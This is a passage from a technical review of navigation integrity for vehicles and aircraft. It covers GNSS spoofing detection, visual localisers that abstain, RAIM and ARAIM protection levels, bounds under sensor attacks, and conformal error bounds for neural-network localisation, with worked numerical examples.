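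At the new location, the detector gave almost every spoofed window a higher probability than almost every normal one, so a different threshold would have removed most of the false alarms. Choosing that threshold would require labelled examples from the new location, which a car doesn't have on its first visit. The normal and spoofed data also came from separate recording sessions, so the network may have been recognising differences between the sessions as well as signs of spoofing.

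### What a running total adds

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026), by the same researchers, adds a running total, similar to CUSUM, to the network's inputs. When this was removed, recall on Dataset 1 fell from 85 to 12 percent, and the delay before an alarm rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds. The paper's comparison of methods also shows that F1 is a poor guide to delay. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, had a slightly higher F1 than the new network (0.930 against 0.914) but took 14.5 seconds to raise an alarm.

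On Dataset 2, the new version scored 0.957 but missed one of the four attacks. On Dataset 3, its average delay was 35 seconds and it raised two false alarms, while a plain Kalman-filter detector took 25.5 seconds and raised none. That drive had only 231 normal observations, so the Kalman detector's lack of false alarms is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1.3 percent.

*Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation* (Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Alabama and Clemson University, describes a detector that checks GNSS against the car's own sensors. One network predicts the distance travelled from the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, and a separate classifier recognises turns. A mismatch with GNSS in either one triggers an alarm. The paper warns that slow drifts can mislead a vehicle without triggering alarms,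 and it reports an accuracy of 97.3 percent for the distance check. However, it evaluated the system on three jumps to a neighbouring street block and six turns in which GNSS showed the opposite direction. The system detected all nine, but an ordinary innovation gate would also catch a jump of a whole block, so these results provide little evidence that it can detect slow drift.

### Whether the scores carry over to new attacks

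Most published scores come from training and test data recorded in similar conditions. Careless splitting makes the two sets even more alike. *GPS-IDS* split its recordings sample by sample, so almost identical neighbouring moments could appear in both sets. Sabir and colleagues avoided this by keeping whole segments together, but even then the attacks in the test set can resemble those in training.

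Detectors that look for signs of spoofing in the radio signal itself can become much less accurate on datasets other than those used for training. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Marata, Sankari and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier detectors tested this way. One had an accuracy above 99 percent on familiar data but 62 to 78 percent across datasets, and only 44 percent on one of them. In another study, accuracy ranged from 52 to 99.9 percent, and detectors trained on complex attacks did better than those trained on simple ones.

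Marata and colleagues report more than 95 percent accuracy for their own method, which trains on several kinds of attack so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. To reach that accuracy, it needs a small sample of data from the new attack. The method could help an operator who has already recorded such an attack, but the reported accuracy does not measure how well it would detect the first attack of a new kind.

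Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IriSig-Spoof*, found a similar problem with signals from Iridium communication satellites. A detector that was almost perfect in a familiar environment could rate genuine signals as more suspicious than false ones in a new environment. Moving the threshold cannot fix this reversed ranking, although it can fix the false alarms on Dataset 2.

### When a visual localiser should give no answer

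Networks such as VGGT return a camera pose for nearly every image, so the software around them has to check which poses are reliable. A system that can abstain from giving a pose is less likely to make a confident mistake.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Induced Consensus for Selective Posed-Reference Visual Localization*, compare several answers to the same question. Their system, RIC-Loc, finds eight stored images with known poses that resemble the new image and passes all nine through VGGT together. Each stored image then gives its own estimate of the new camera's position:

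camera position = stored image's position + scale × predicted displacement

The displacement runs from the stored camera to the new one, and RIC-Loc uses the stored image's known orientation to rotate it into the map's coordinates. A robust average of the eight estimates gives the final position, and their spread gives one measure of reliability. A second measure estimates how tightly the matched points constrain the position, much as the matrix H does in scan matching. RIC-Loc divides each measure by its typical value and uses the larger result as its score. If the score exceeds a threshold, it returns no pose.

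Kang and colleagues measured how often a failed pose received a worse score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The combined score ranked them correctly 82 percent of the time on short indoor videos and 77 percent outdoors. In the plain, repetitive corridors of a Seoul underground station, the matched-point measure alone did best, at about 81 percent on both floors tested. The spread of the estimates reached only 62 and 69 percent there, possibly because all eight can fall in the same wrong corridor. The gap between the best and second-best image match was little better than guessing in every setting, at 52 to 55 percent.

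The next table shows the results of abstention in the station. A pose counted as a failure if it was off by more than 0.25 metres or 2 degrees, and as a gross failure if it was off by more than 5 metres or 20 degrees.

| Floor | Share of all images answered | Failed | Gross failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 75% | 46% | 14.5% |
| B1 | 60% | 35% | 1.7% |
| B1 | 37% | 24% | 0.3% |
| B2 | 47% | 49% | 25.6% |
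| B2 | 38% | 39% | 13.3% |
| B2 | 24% | 26% | 2.8% |

The shares start below 100 percent because RIC-Loc could not compute a reliability score for the other images. Abstention removed most of the gross failures, but even after RIC-Loc rejected three quarters of the images on floor B2, a quarter of its remaining estimates missed the 0.25-metre target. Abstention also discarded useful estimates. MASt3R, which gives an estimate for every image, placed 54 percent of all B2 images within 1 metre and 5 degrees, compared with 34 percent for RIC-Loc. RIC-Loc took 1.9 to 3.4 seconds per image, so a moving vehicle would need another source of position between estimates.

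### Whether reported uncertainties match real errors

A score can rank poses well without giving the right size of error in metres. To check the size, researchers need the true position so they can compute the normalised estimation error squared. This has the same form as q but uses the actual position error and its reported covariance. If the covariance is right, its average equals the number of position dimensions.

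On the road, only the innovation version is available, and it tests the sum of the two variances, not each one separately. In the Kalman example, swapping the predicted variance of 0.04 with the measurement variance of 0.01 leaves S at 0.05, so the size of each innovation still looks normal, but the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Checking whether successive innovations are correlated can reveal such an error over time.

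RIC-Loc's reported uncertainties were far too small. If they had been accurate, about 97 percent of true positions would have been within three reported standard deviations of the estimate, but in the tests only 35 to 40 percent were. Kang and colleagues attribute this to treating the eight estimates as independent, although all come from the same pass through the network. Yan and colleagues describe the same mistake in navigation generally, where ignoring the dependence between sources makes their combined uncertainty look too small.

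The effect is easy to calculate. Averaging eight independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, reduces it to 1/√8, or 0.35 metres. If half of each estimate's variance comes from an error they all share, averaging cannot reduce that half:

√(0.5 + 0.5/8) = 0.75 metres

The reported uncertainty would then be less than half the true one, and adding more stored images would widen the gap.

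Multiplying RIC-Loc's uncertainties by a constant would not fully correct them. On the short indoor videos, 5 percent of true positions were within one reported standard deviation and 35 percent were within three. On floor B2 of the station, the same widening raised the share only from 27 to 40 percent, because many errors were much larger than the reported uncertainty. A factor chosen on the indoor videos would therefore still be too small to cover many of the station's worst errors.

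## Protection levels for undetected faults

A fault that passes every test can still move the position estimate, but usually only by a limited amount, because a larger fault would probably have triggered an alarm. Aviation engineers use this fact to calculate a protection level, a bound on the position error that allows for faults the detector has missed. A vehicle can compute the bound as it moves, without knowing its true position. The bound holds only for the faults the engineers have listed, with the probabilities they have assigned. The list and the probabilities are both hard to establish for neural networks and deliberate attacks.

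### Alert limits and protection levels

The alert limit is the largest error an operation can tolerate, so engineers set it in advance. Saleh and colleagues give a sideways limit of 0.72 metres for a mid-size car on a freeway (the 0.57 metres quoted earlier also allows for larger vehicles). For an aircraft following satellite guidance down to 200 feet, the vertical limit is 35 metres.

The protection level changes from moment to moment with the number, quality and arrangement of the measurements. While it is below the alert limit, the position is available, meaning the vehicle may use it. When it rises above the limit, the software declares the position unavailable, even if the estimate is accurate. The position error would almost never exceed a protection level of a kilometre, but a level that large would always be above the alert limit, so the position would never be available.

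Hazardous misleading information occurs when the position error exceeds the alert limit, but the software still reports the position as available and gives no warning within a set time. The probability of this event is the integrity risk. Saleh and colleagues quote an allowed rate of one failure in 100 million hours for the freeway car. For protecting pedestrians and cyclists, they quote an alert limit of 0.4 metres and a one-second deadline for the warning. The European Space Agency describes accuracy as a property of a system as a whole and integrity as a real-time criterion for whether to use it.

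After a test, engineers check protection levels with a Stanford diagram, which needs a reference trajectory. Each point shows the true error at one moment on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. At points above the diagonal, the protection level exceeded the true error, so the bound held. A horizontal line marks the alert limit, and positions are available below it and unavailable above it. With a limit of 0.72 metres, five moments might fall as follows.

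| True error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.6 m | Normal operation |
| 0.3 m | 0.9 m | Unavailable, although the estimate was good |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | Misleading, but within the alert limit |
| 0.9 m | 0.5 m | Hazardous misleading information |
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | Bound failed, but the position was already unavailable |

### How RAIM bounds a fault it has missed

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) dates from the 1980s. When a receiver has more measurements than it needs, RAIM checks whether they are consistent, usually with a chi-squared test on the residuals. If they pass, it calculates how large an error an undetected fault could still be causing.

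Take three sensors that measure the same coordinate, each with noise of 0.1 metres, and average their readings. If one sensor has an additional error of b, the average moves by b/3. The faulty reading then lies 2b/3 from the average and each of the others lies b/3 from it on the opposite side. Leaving out noise, the combined size of the residuals is

√(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) × b = 0.82b

The ratio of the position error to the residual is called the slope:

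slope = (b/3) / 0.82b = 0.41

The fault causes 0.41 metres of position error for every metre of residual, a slope of 0.41. A steep slope is dangerous because a fault can then cause a large position error while producing only a small residual, which the test may miss.

The protection level also depends on a risk budget. Suppose that, each time the software computes a position, the allowed false-alarm probability and the allowed integrity risk are both 1 in 100,000. Half of the integrity risk goes to ordinary noise and half to faults. Each sensor is faulty with a probability of 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. The calculation then has five steps:

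1. Without a fault, the residual exceeds 0.48 metres once in 100,000 tests, so this is the alarm threshold.
2. The probability that one of the three sensors is faulty is about 3 in 10,000, and the budget for faults is 5 in a million. The test may therefore miss one fault in 60.
3. The test misses one in 60 faults when the fault's own contribution to the residual is 0.68 metres, which corresponds to a sensor error of 0.84 metres. It misses larger faults less often.
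4. Multiplying 0.68 metres by the slope gives a position error of 0.28 metres.
5. The average of three good readings has a standard deviation of 0.058 metres. Its noise exceeds 4.56 times this value, or 0.26 metres, with a probability of 5 in a million.

The protection level is the sum of the fault and noise terms:

0.28 + 0.26 = 0.54 metres

These sensors would be available to a car with an alert limit of 0.72 metres, but never on a narrow local road with a limit of 0.29 metres. Their typical error is only 6 centimetres, so most of the error bound covers rare events.

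If all three sensors were wrong by the same amount, the residual would be zero and the slope infinite. No residual test can bound an unrestricted fault, so every protection level holds only for a limited list of faults.

### Listing the faults

The original form of RAIM protects only the horizontal position and assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this single-fault assumption failed between 28 May and 2 June 2002, when an erroneous ionospheric correction caused range errors of up to 16 metres on several GPS satellites at once.

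Advanced RAIM uses several satellite constellations and an explicit list of fault hypotheses. One hypothesis might be that satellite 7 is faulty, another that satellites 7 and 12 are, and another that a whole constellation is. Each has a prior probability, and the list omits combinations so unlikely that together they account for only a small part of the risk budget.

The most common version of the calculation, solution separation, solves for the position again without the suspect measurements. In the three-sensor example, if sensor 1 is faulty, the average of the other two is still sound. The test passes only if the full average lies within a threshold T of that average. The full average can therefore be wrong by at most T plus the error of the two good sensors. Leaving out constant biases, the total risk at a protection level PL is

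risk = 2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ pₘ Q((PL − Tₘ)/σₘ)

Here Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the full average, 0.058 metres. For each fault hypothesis m, pₘ is its probability, σₘ is the standard deviation without the suspect sensor (0.071 metres) and Tₘ is the threshold (0.19 metres for the same false-alarm budget). The protection level, the value at which the risk equals its budget, is 0.32 metres.

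This is much lower than 0.54 metres for the same sensors and budget. The residual method adds a noise margin of 4.56 standard deviations to the worst missed fault, as if both were equally likely. Solution separation multiplies the noise probability by the probability of the fault, so a much smaller margin is enough.

A stricter budget can make the calculation impossible. The probability that two of the three sensors are faulty at once is about 3 in 100 million. That is a small fraction of a budget of 1 in 100,000, but more than the whole of a budget of 1 in 100 million. With the stricter budget, a calculation that covers only single faults cannot produce a protection level, however accurate the sensors are.

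Protection levels also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Orbit and clock errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution, so a Gaussian wide enough to cover the tails overstates the common errors. In worldwide simulations based on real data, Yan, Jin and colleagues used error distributions that follow the measured tails more closely. With GPS alone, their vertical protection level stayed below 45 metres 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 metres for the Gaussian method. With Galileo added, the Gaussian bound rose above 60 metres because of Galileo's heavy tails, while the new bound stayed below 40. More measurements can therefore loosen a bound if the software models their errors crudely. Even the new method met the 35-metre limit only a little over 92 percent of the time.

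### Runway corners found by a neural network

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies residual-based RAIM to an aircraft that locates itself with a camera. A neural network finds points with known coordinates, such as the four corners of the runway, and outputs an uncertainty for each. An optimiser then finds the aircraft pose that best fits the points. A fault occurs, for example, when the network mistakes another marking for a corner.

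The method approximates the camera geometry with a linear model around the estimated pose. It then follows the five steps above for each of the six components of the pose, using the steepest slope over all the listed faults. A fault now has two parts, one horizontal and one vertical in the image, so the method also searches for the fault direction that shifts the estimated pose most for a given residual.

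Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, seen from 1 kilometre away at a height of 150 metres. Each point had one pixel of noise and a fault probability of 1 in 10,000, and the risk budget was the same as in the three-sensor example. With the four runway corners as points, the protection level along the approach direction exceeded 400 metres. With 30 points along the runway edges, it fell below 26 metres.

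The along-track bound is large partly because a camera facing the runway measures distance poorly. With this camera, the near end of the runway is about 370 pixels wide. Moving the aircraft 10 metres closer widens it by less than 4 pixels, while moving 10 metres sideways shifts the near corners by more than 70. Tilting the camera up or down also moves the points in nearly the same way as flying forward, so the optimiser can confuse the two. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the position bounds fell about tenfold. At 2 kilometres, the along-track bound fell from above 700 metres to below 140, and the sideways bound was about 2.5 metres.

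Four corners also provide little redundancy. They give eight image coordinates for six unknowns, so the residual has only two degrees of freedom, and the estimated pose can absorb almost all of the error from a fault in one corner. Thirty points give 60 coordinates, so one wrong point is much less likely to shift the pose without being inconsistent with the rest.

According to the paper's analysis, the noise term falls with the square root of the number of points, and the fault term falls slightly faster, with the three-quarters power. Going from four points to 30 would then reduce the bound by a factor of 2.7 to 4.5. The actual reduction was more than 15-fold, so most of it came from no longer relying on just four corners, where faults are nearly undetectable. Between 20 and 30 points, the bound fell only from about 32 to 26 metres, in line with the square-root rule.

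The simulation gave every point independent noise. In a real image, one network finds all 30 points, and glare or a misread edge could shift many of them together. Bruvik and colleagues name a misidentified runway edge as a possible fault, but their calculations cover at most two faulty points. An edge fault could affect half of the 30 points, so the 26-metre figure does not account for such a fault.

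### Neural networks have no fault record

Operators have monitored navigation satellites for decades and can estimate how often the satellites fail. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no such record exists for networks that find runway corners, so they assumed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and left measuring it to future work.

In the three-sensor example, if the true fault rate were 1 in 1,000, the correct protection level would be 0.58 metres instead of 0.54, so a moderate error in the rate changes the bound only slightly. But software that kept using the lower rate would still report 0.54 metres, with a risk of up to nearly six times the budget. At a rate of 1 in 100, the probability of two simultaneous faults would exceed the budget, and the calculation would have to include pairs of faults.

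One defence of the method is that a fault rate is much easier to measure than the integrity risk itself. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent predictions without a fault. The redundancy test then reduces the risk further by a factor the developer can calculate. This defence holds only if the test images represent the conditions of use. A rate measured on clear days is a poor guide to the rate in fog, and the experiments with degraded cameras showed that a small loss of visibility can cause many errors at once. A system could use a separate, higher rate for each kind of weather, but it would then have to recognise the weather correctly.

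### Satellite and inertial positioning between tall buildings

Advanced RAIM is harder to use in street canyons than on an airport approach because façades block some satellites and reflect the signals of others. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a factor graph that combines satellite and inertial measurements over the last 15 seconds. For each fault hypothesis, it removes the effect of the suspect satellite measurements from the current estimate instead of solving the whole graph again. This reduced the time for these calculations by 65 percent compared with inverting the full matrix each time.

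The software lists faults in single satellites, faults in whole constellations, and every pair of these faults. The assumed fault probability is 1 in 100,000 for a satellite and 1 in 10,000 for a constellation, and the total risk budget is 1 in 10 million. Listing only single-satellite faults could not meet this budget at any moment of the main test. Including constellation faults could, but the omitted combinations took up 88 percent of the budget on average. Adding pairs made the risk from omitted combinations negligible, but required about 170 hypotheses per position.

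Hu and colleagues tested the method on two drives in Hong Kong, with a horizontal alert limit of 15 metres. They compared it with ordinary satellite-only RAIM, which used a different risk model.

| Horizontal result | Open road, 21.8 km | Dense streets, 4.5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 7.9 m | 5.0 m |
| Largest error with a valid bound | 11.7 m | 56.5 m |
| Average protection level, RAIM | 42.9 m | 192.9 m |
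| Average protection level, new method | 12.9 m | 26.0 m |
| Share of time available, RAIM | 0% | 0% |
| Share of time available, new method | 87.7% | 20.8% |

Every valid protection level exceeded the true error, but in the dense streets the position was available only a fifth of the time. The 15-metre limit suits tasks such as road charging but is far too loose for keeping a car in its lane.

The perfect record is weak evidence for its size because position errors change slowly. More than a thousand positions per drive amounted to only 9 to 44 independent samples, depending on the drive and direction. With no failures in so few samples, the true failure rate could still be between 7 and 32 percent. On the open road, a horizontal error took about 55 seconds to become independent of its earlier value, so collecting the roughly 30 million independent samples needed to verify a risk of 1 in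 10 million directly would take more than 50 years of driving.

The team also added false range errors to recorded satellite data. The screening steps removed large errors in one or two satellites, and a more complex error affecting several GPS satellites triggered an alarm after six seconds. A fault affecting two satellites stayed just below the alarm threshold, but the horizontal error of 9.6 metres was within the protection level of 14.1 metres.

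A fault that began several seconds earlier is harder to bound because it has also affected older measurements in the graph. The calculation removes only the satellite's current measurement, so the comparison solution still contains part of the fault. This is a serious weakness against slow spoofing. The bound held against one slowly growing error in the tests, but Hu and colleagues note that a single test does not establish general protection.

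### Integrity and credibility

Yan and colleagues distinguish integrity from credibility, which are easy to confuse. Integrity concerns whether the risk of using a dangerously wrong position without warning is low enough for a particular operation. Credibility concerns whether the evidence justifies the uncertainty or risk that a system reports. An integrity calculation can be done correctly and still use figures that lack good evidence.

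Calculating a protection level requires assumptions about the normal error model, the dependence between errors, the list of faults and the probabilities of those faults. In one hypothetical case, the error grows, but the reported uncertainty grows with it and the system withdraws the position in time. Accuracy is poor, but the reported uncertainty is credible and integrity holds. In a second case, the error is small, but the software has ignored a dependence between two sensors. The reported uncertainty is therefore too small to be credible, although nothing has gone wrong yet. In a third case, a dangerous error occurs without a warning. This calls for an investigation, but a single event doesn't show whether an assumption was false or the error was one of the rare failures that the risk budget allowed.

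The open-road drive in Hong Kong is a real example of the second case. If the factor graph's reported uncertainty had been right, at most 0.27 percent of horizontal errors would have exceeded three standard deviations, but 79 percent did. The model assumed errors that average out, but the estimate was several metres too far north for most of the drive, probably because of a slowly changing atmospheric delay. A bound based only on the reported uncertainty failed once, by 2 centimetres, which is less than the error of the reference trajectory. The full protection level was 0.44 metres above the true error at that moment. It held partly because Hu and colleagues had allowed a constant bias of up to 2 metres in every satellite measurement, a figure they chose rather than derived from data.

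### Learned protection levels

Another approach trains a network to estimate the position error directly, without a list of faults. Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, did this for a car that compares camera images with a lidar map. Their method works as follows:

1. It chooses 24 positions at random around the current estimate.
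2. For each one, it draws the map as a camera there would see it. A network compares this view with the real image and predicts the position error and its variance.
3. It subtracts the known offset of each position, which gives 24 predictions of the same error in the original estimate.
4. It gives less weight to predictions far from the median and combines them into one probability distribution.
5. It reads the protection level from the tails of this distribution.

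Where the network is unreliable or the street has repeating features, the 24 predictions spread out and the protection level grows. Gupta and Gao set the allowed risk at 1 percent. On a KITTI drive not used for training, the protection levels exceeded the true error in about 99 percent of cases. In many of the remaining cases, the protection level was above the alert limit, so the system still flagged the position as unsafe.

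The result matches the target, but 1 percent is a very high risk by aviation standards. At ten images a second, it allows an average of one failure every ten seconds. The lidar map came from the same drive as the images, so it contained no outdated buildings or parked cars, and the position estimates were random displacements from the truth, not a real localiser's output. Most importantly, the 24 predictions come from one network and one image, so they can share an error, as RIC-Loc's eight estimates can, and the protection level then stays small. The next section covers statistical methods such as conformal prediction, which use a record of past errors instead of an assumed error distribution.

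### When one attacker corrupts several measurements

RAIM usually treats faults as independent, so two faults that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 have a joint probability of 1 in 100 million. An attacker who can deceive one receiver channel or alter one part of an image can often affect several measurements together, in which case multiplying the probabilities greatly understates the risk.

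In the three-sensor example, if two sensors are wrong by b in the same direction, the average moves by 2b/3 but the residual is still 0.82b, so the slope doubles to 0.82. The test cannot distinguish this fault from an error of −b in the third sensor.

One reply is to list the shared cause as a separate fault, as Advanced RAIM does for whole constellations. This covers a false signal that imitates only GPS. Hu and colleagues list at most two simultaneous faults, so they omit a fault in all three constellations used on the open road. That combination has a probability of one in a trillion if the faults are independent, but it is certain if someone imitates all three constellations, and no satellite measurement would then be left to reveal the error.

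A more cautious reply is to drop the fault probabilities and assume that an attack is under way. The test must then miss no more than 5 attacks in a million. The residual method gives these protection levels for the three sensors:

| Faults allowed for | Protection level |
|---|---|
| One sensor, with a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.54 m |
| Up to two sensors, independent, at the same rate | 0.82 m |
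| One sensor, certainly under attack | 0.64 m |
| Two sensors, certainly under attack | 1.01 m |
| All three sensors under attack | No finite bound |

Assuming that an attack is certain adds only 0.10 metres to the protection level when one sensor is affected. The number of sensors the attacker can reach matters far more than the likelihood of an attack, and engineers can at least use the vehicle's design to argue for a particular number.

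Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, studied the worst case, in which the attacker replaces every measurement. They assume only that the attacker wants to avoid detection, so the innovation must stay below the alarm threshold. The disturbances also have a known maximum size. In their example, which has no physical units, the largest possible error without an attack is 1.22. With the threshold at 1.72, just high enough to prevent false alarms, the bound under attack is

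9.97 × 0.5 + 8.36 × 1.72 = 19.4

The first product is the effect of disturbances of up to 0.5, which genuine measurements no longer correct. The second is the effect of the false innovations. Lowering the threshold shrinks only the second. Even a threshold of zero would leave a bound of about 5, four times the normal one, and would trigger alarms constantly. In tests on 1,000 random systems, lowering the threshold by a quarter often caused few extra false alarms, but in this example it would reduce the bound only to about 15.8.

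Stafström and colleagues also redesigned the estimator to rely less on its measurements. This reduced the damage an attack could cause but usually increased the largest error in normal operation.

The bound is finite in the example because errors in that system die away without correction, whereas errors in a vehicle's position do not. A false velocity of 5 centimetres per second adds 3 metres of position error a minute for as long as it lasts. The paper proves that in any system where errors do not die away, an undetected attacker who controls all the sensors can make the error grow without limit. A finite bound on a vehicle's position error therefore needs either a limit on how long the attack can last or an absolute measurement that the attacker cannot change.

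## Statistical and set-based error bounds for learned localisation

Computing a protection level requires a list of faults and a probability for each, which nobody has for most neural networks. Without either, conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to construct a region that contains the true pose with a chosen probability. Set-based methods assume that every measurement error stays within a fixed limit, and keep every pose that fits the measurements within that limit.

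### From past errors to a bound

The usual version, split conformal prediction, treats the localisation network as finished and doesn't retrain it. It has four steps:

1. Collect L cases that the network did not see in training and for which the true pose is known. This is the calibration set.
2. Compute an error score for each case, such as the distance in metres between the estimated and true positions.
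3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(1 − δ)(L + 1)⌉, where δ is the allowed failure probability and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new estimate, return every pose whose score would be no larger than that value.

With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90 percent, δ is 0.1 and the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.42 metres, the region is a circle of radius 0.42 metres around each new estimate.

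The proof assumes that the new error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors. It then has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. The proof doesn't require Gaussian noise or a good network, although a poor network gets a larger region.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With a calibration set of 99 errors, the coverage of any one bound would usually lie between about 83 and 95 percent, and a larger set narrows this range.

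The choice of score affects the size and shape of the region. Marques, Ghaffari and Berenson (2025), in *Lies We Can Trust*, predicted where a small wheeled robot would be half a second after a command. A robot that drives forward with an uncertain heading ends up somewhere along an arc, so a score that accounts for this gives a banana-shaped region instead of an ellipse. In all 625 simulated test cases, their regions were smaller than those of every other method that reached the 90 percent target. Uncalibrated Kalman-type filters did not reach that target. The method assumes the robot's starting pose is known exactly, so its regions do not account for drift from earlier steps.

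### How many calibration cases a small risk needs

The rank in step 3 can't exceed L, because there is no larger error to choose. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which applies conformal regions to the predicted paths of moving obstacles, states this limit as

δ ≥ 1/(L + 1)

For a failure probability of one in 100,000, the number of errors L must be at least 99,999. With only 99 errors, the formula requires the 100th smallest, which does not exist, so the only valid region is the whole space. Even with 99,999 errors, the bound is the largest one, so a single unusual case determines it.

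A camera at 30 frames a second records 99,999 frames in under an hour, but neighbouring frames are far from independent. On the open road in Hong Kong, errors were independent when spaced 55 seconds apart. At that spacing, collecting 99,999 independent cases would take about 1,500 hours of driving.

The guarantee also applies to only one estimate at a time. To cover N estimates together, *Safe-Ballbot* divides the allowed risk by N. A 1 percent risk over 100 steps therefore leaves 0.01 percent for each step, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. This method cannot realistically meet the freeway requirement of one failure in 100 million hours, because a system that produces ten estimates a second would need about 3.6 trillion cases.

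These figures are minimums for a finite bound. Nine cases would be enough for a 90 percent target. But Marques and colleagues used 40,500, with 500 for each of 81 combinations of speed and acceleration, so that the data would represent the motions in the test.

### When past errors stop being representative

The proof assumes that the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Errors drawn independently under the same conditions meet this assumption, but errors from a vehicle in use often do not.

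Consecutive video frames share the same light, scene and accumulated drift, so their errors are similar. Marques and colleagues state that calibration data therefore cannot come from a single trajectory. Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson (2026), in *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees*, add that each robot sees only part of its surroundings. They accept that each robot's guarantee is weaker than intended and combine the team's maps to restore the target coverage. They tested this method in simulation.

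Errors change in a new place, so a bound calibrated on streets full of distinctive buildings is a poor guide to the errors in a tunnel. Sensor failure has the same effect. If water on the lens raises the typical error from 0.2 to 2 metres, a bound of 0.42 metres stays the same, because the calculation doesn't account for the new conditions.

Adversaries are worse still, because they can choose the error after engineers have fixed the bound. Adding recorded attacks to the calibration set extends the bound only to future attacks that resemble them and occur about as often.

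A loose enough error bound can remain valid when the error distribution shifts moderately. In *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (2026), one 85 percent region for the errors of a learned model of a robot's velocity remains valid for both the training errors and a shifted set of test errors. A full error distribution, by contrast, would be wrong after any shift. But one cannot tell from the calibration data how large a shift would make the region invalid.

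Including a fault in the calibration data may not be enough either. If the fault affects 5 percent of cases and the coverage target is 90 percent, the region can miss the true position in every faulty case and still meet the target.

### What average coverage leaves out

Ideally, a vehicle would have 90 percent coverage for the particular image in front of it. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) cites a proof that no finite calibration set can guarantee this unless the region includes every possible answer. It instead divides the inputs into groups and calibrates each one separately. Each group needs its own data, so ten groups, each with a risk of one in 100,000, would need about a million cases in total.

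Pathak and Seifi (2026), in *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, studied the problem with head-worn cameras. They used recordings of 12 people working in kitchens and predicted the camera's pose 10, 20 or 30 frames ahead with three different methods. Their score combines rotation and position errors:

score = √(w_R × rotation error² + w_T × position error²)

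The rotation error is the angle between the true and predicted orientations, and the weights w_R and w_T put angles and distances on a common scale. With a single bound for all frames, overall coverage was close to the 90 percent target. For the quarter of frames with the largest errors, coverage averaged only about 60 percent and was below 90 percent in all 108 combinations of person, method and prediction time.

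This gap follows from arithmetic. A fixed bound misses the largest errors, so if it misses 10 percent of all frames, those frames make up two fifths of the quarter of frames with the largest errors, and coverage in that quarter must be 60 percent whatever the camera or method. The result does not show that coverage is poor in any condition a robot could recognise in advance, such as darkness or fast motion.

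Coverage in each participant's worst quarter ranged from 24 to 86 percent, which implies overall coverage of 81 to 96 percent. Pathak and Seifi calibrated on the first half of each person's recordings and tested on the second half, so even with the same person and camera, exchangeability could fail badly enough to double the intended failure rate.

### Adapting the bound to each image

To widen the region when a frame looks difficult, Pathak and Seifi divide each calibration error by a predicted difficulty σ. They find the conformal threshold q for these scaled errors, and the bound for a new frame is then

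bound = q × σ

If q is 2, a frame with a predicted difficulty σ of 0.1 gets a bound of 0.2, and one with a σ of 0.5 gets a bound of 1.0. The coverage guarantee holds even if σ is inaccurate, provided the data are exchangeable, because any inaccuracy affects the calibration and test errors in the same way.

One network learned to predict difficulty from 56,000 images recorded by one participant. A smaller network then learned to reproduce those predictions from the camera's motion alone, so the system can set the bound without images. The tests covered other people and used a simple constant-velocity predictor. The table shows coverage for all frames and for the quarter with the largest errors.

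| Calibration participant | Frames ahead | Fixed bound: all | Fixed bound: worst quarter | Adaptive bound: all | Adaptive bound: worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 93.8% | 75.1% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 30 | 93.2% | 72.8% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 93.9% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 94.5% | 78.0% | 94.5% | 87.9% |

The adaptive bound missed about as many frames as the fixed one, but in the first row nearly three quarters of its misses were outside the worst quarter. This change is useful because underestimating a small error is usually less dangerous than underestimating a large one.

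Pathak and Seifi report only coverage, so it is unknown whether the regions are small enough to use. Regions that grow to several metres wide whenever the wearer turns quickly could produce the same coverage figures. Pathak and Seifi leave tests with stronger trackers such as DROID-SLAM to future work. A difficulty estimate based on motion would also miss a problem that affects only the image, such as dirt on the lens of a slowly moving camera.

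### Regions for a whole trajectory and map

A SLAM system needs bounds for both its landmarks and its poses, and the two depend on each other. In *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) represent every region as a polytope, a solid with flat faces. They use conformal prediction to get a region for each point the robot measures, then compute the pose and landmark bounds from those regions geometrically.

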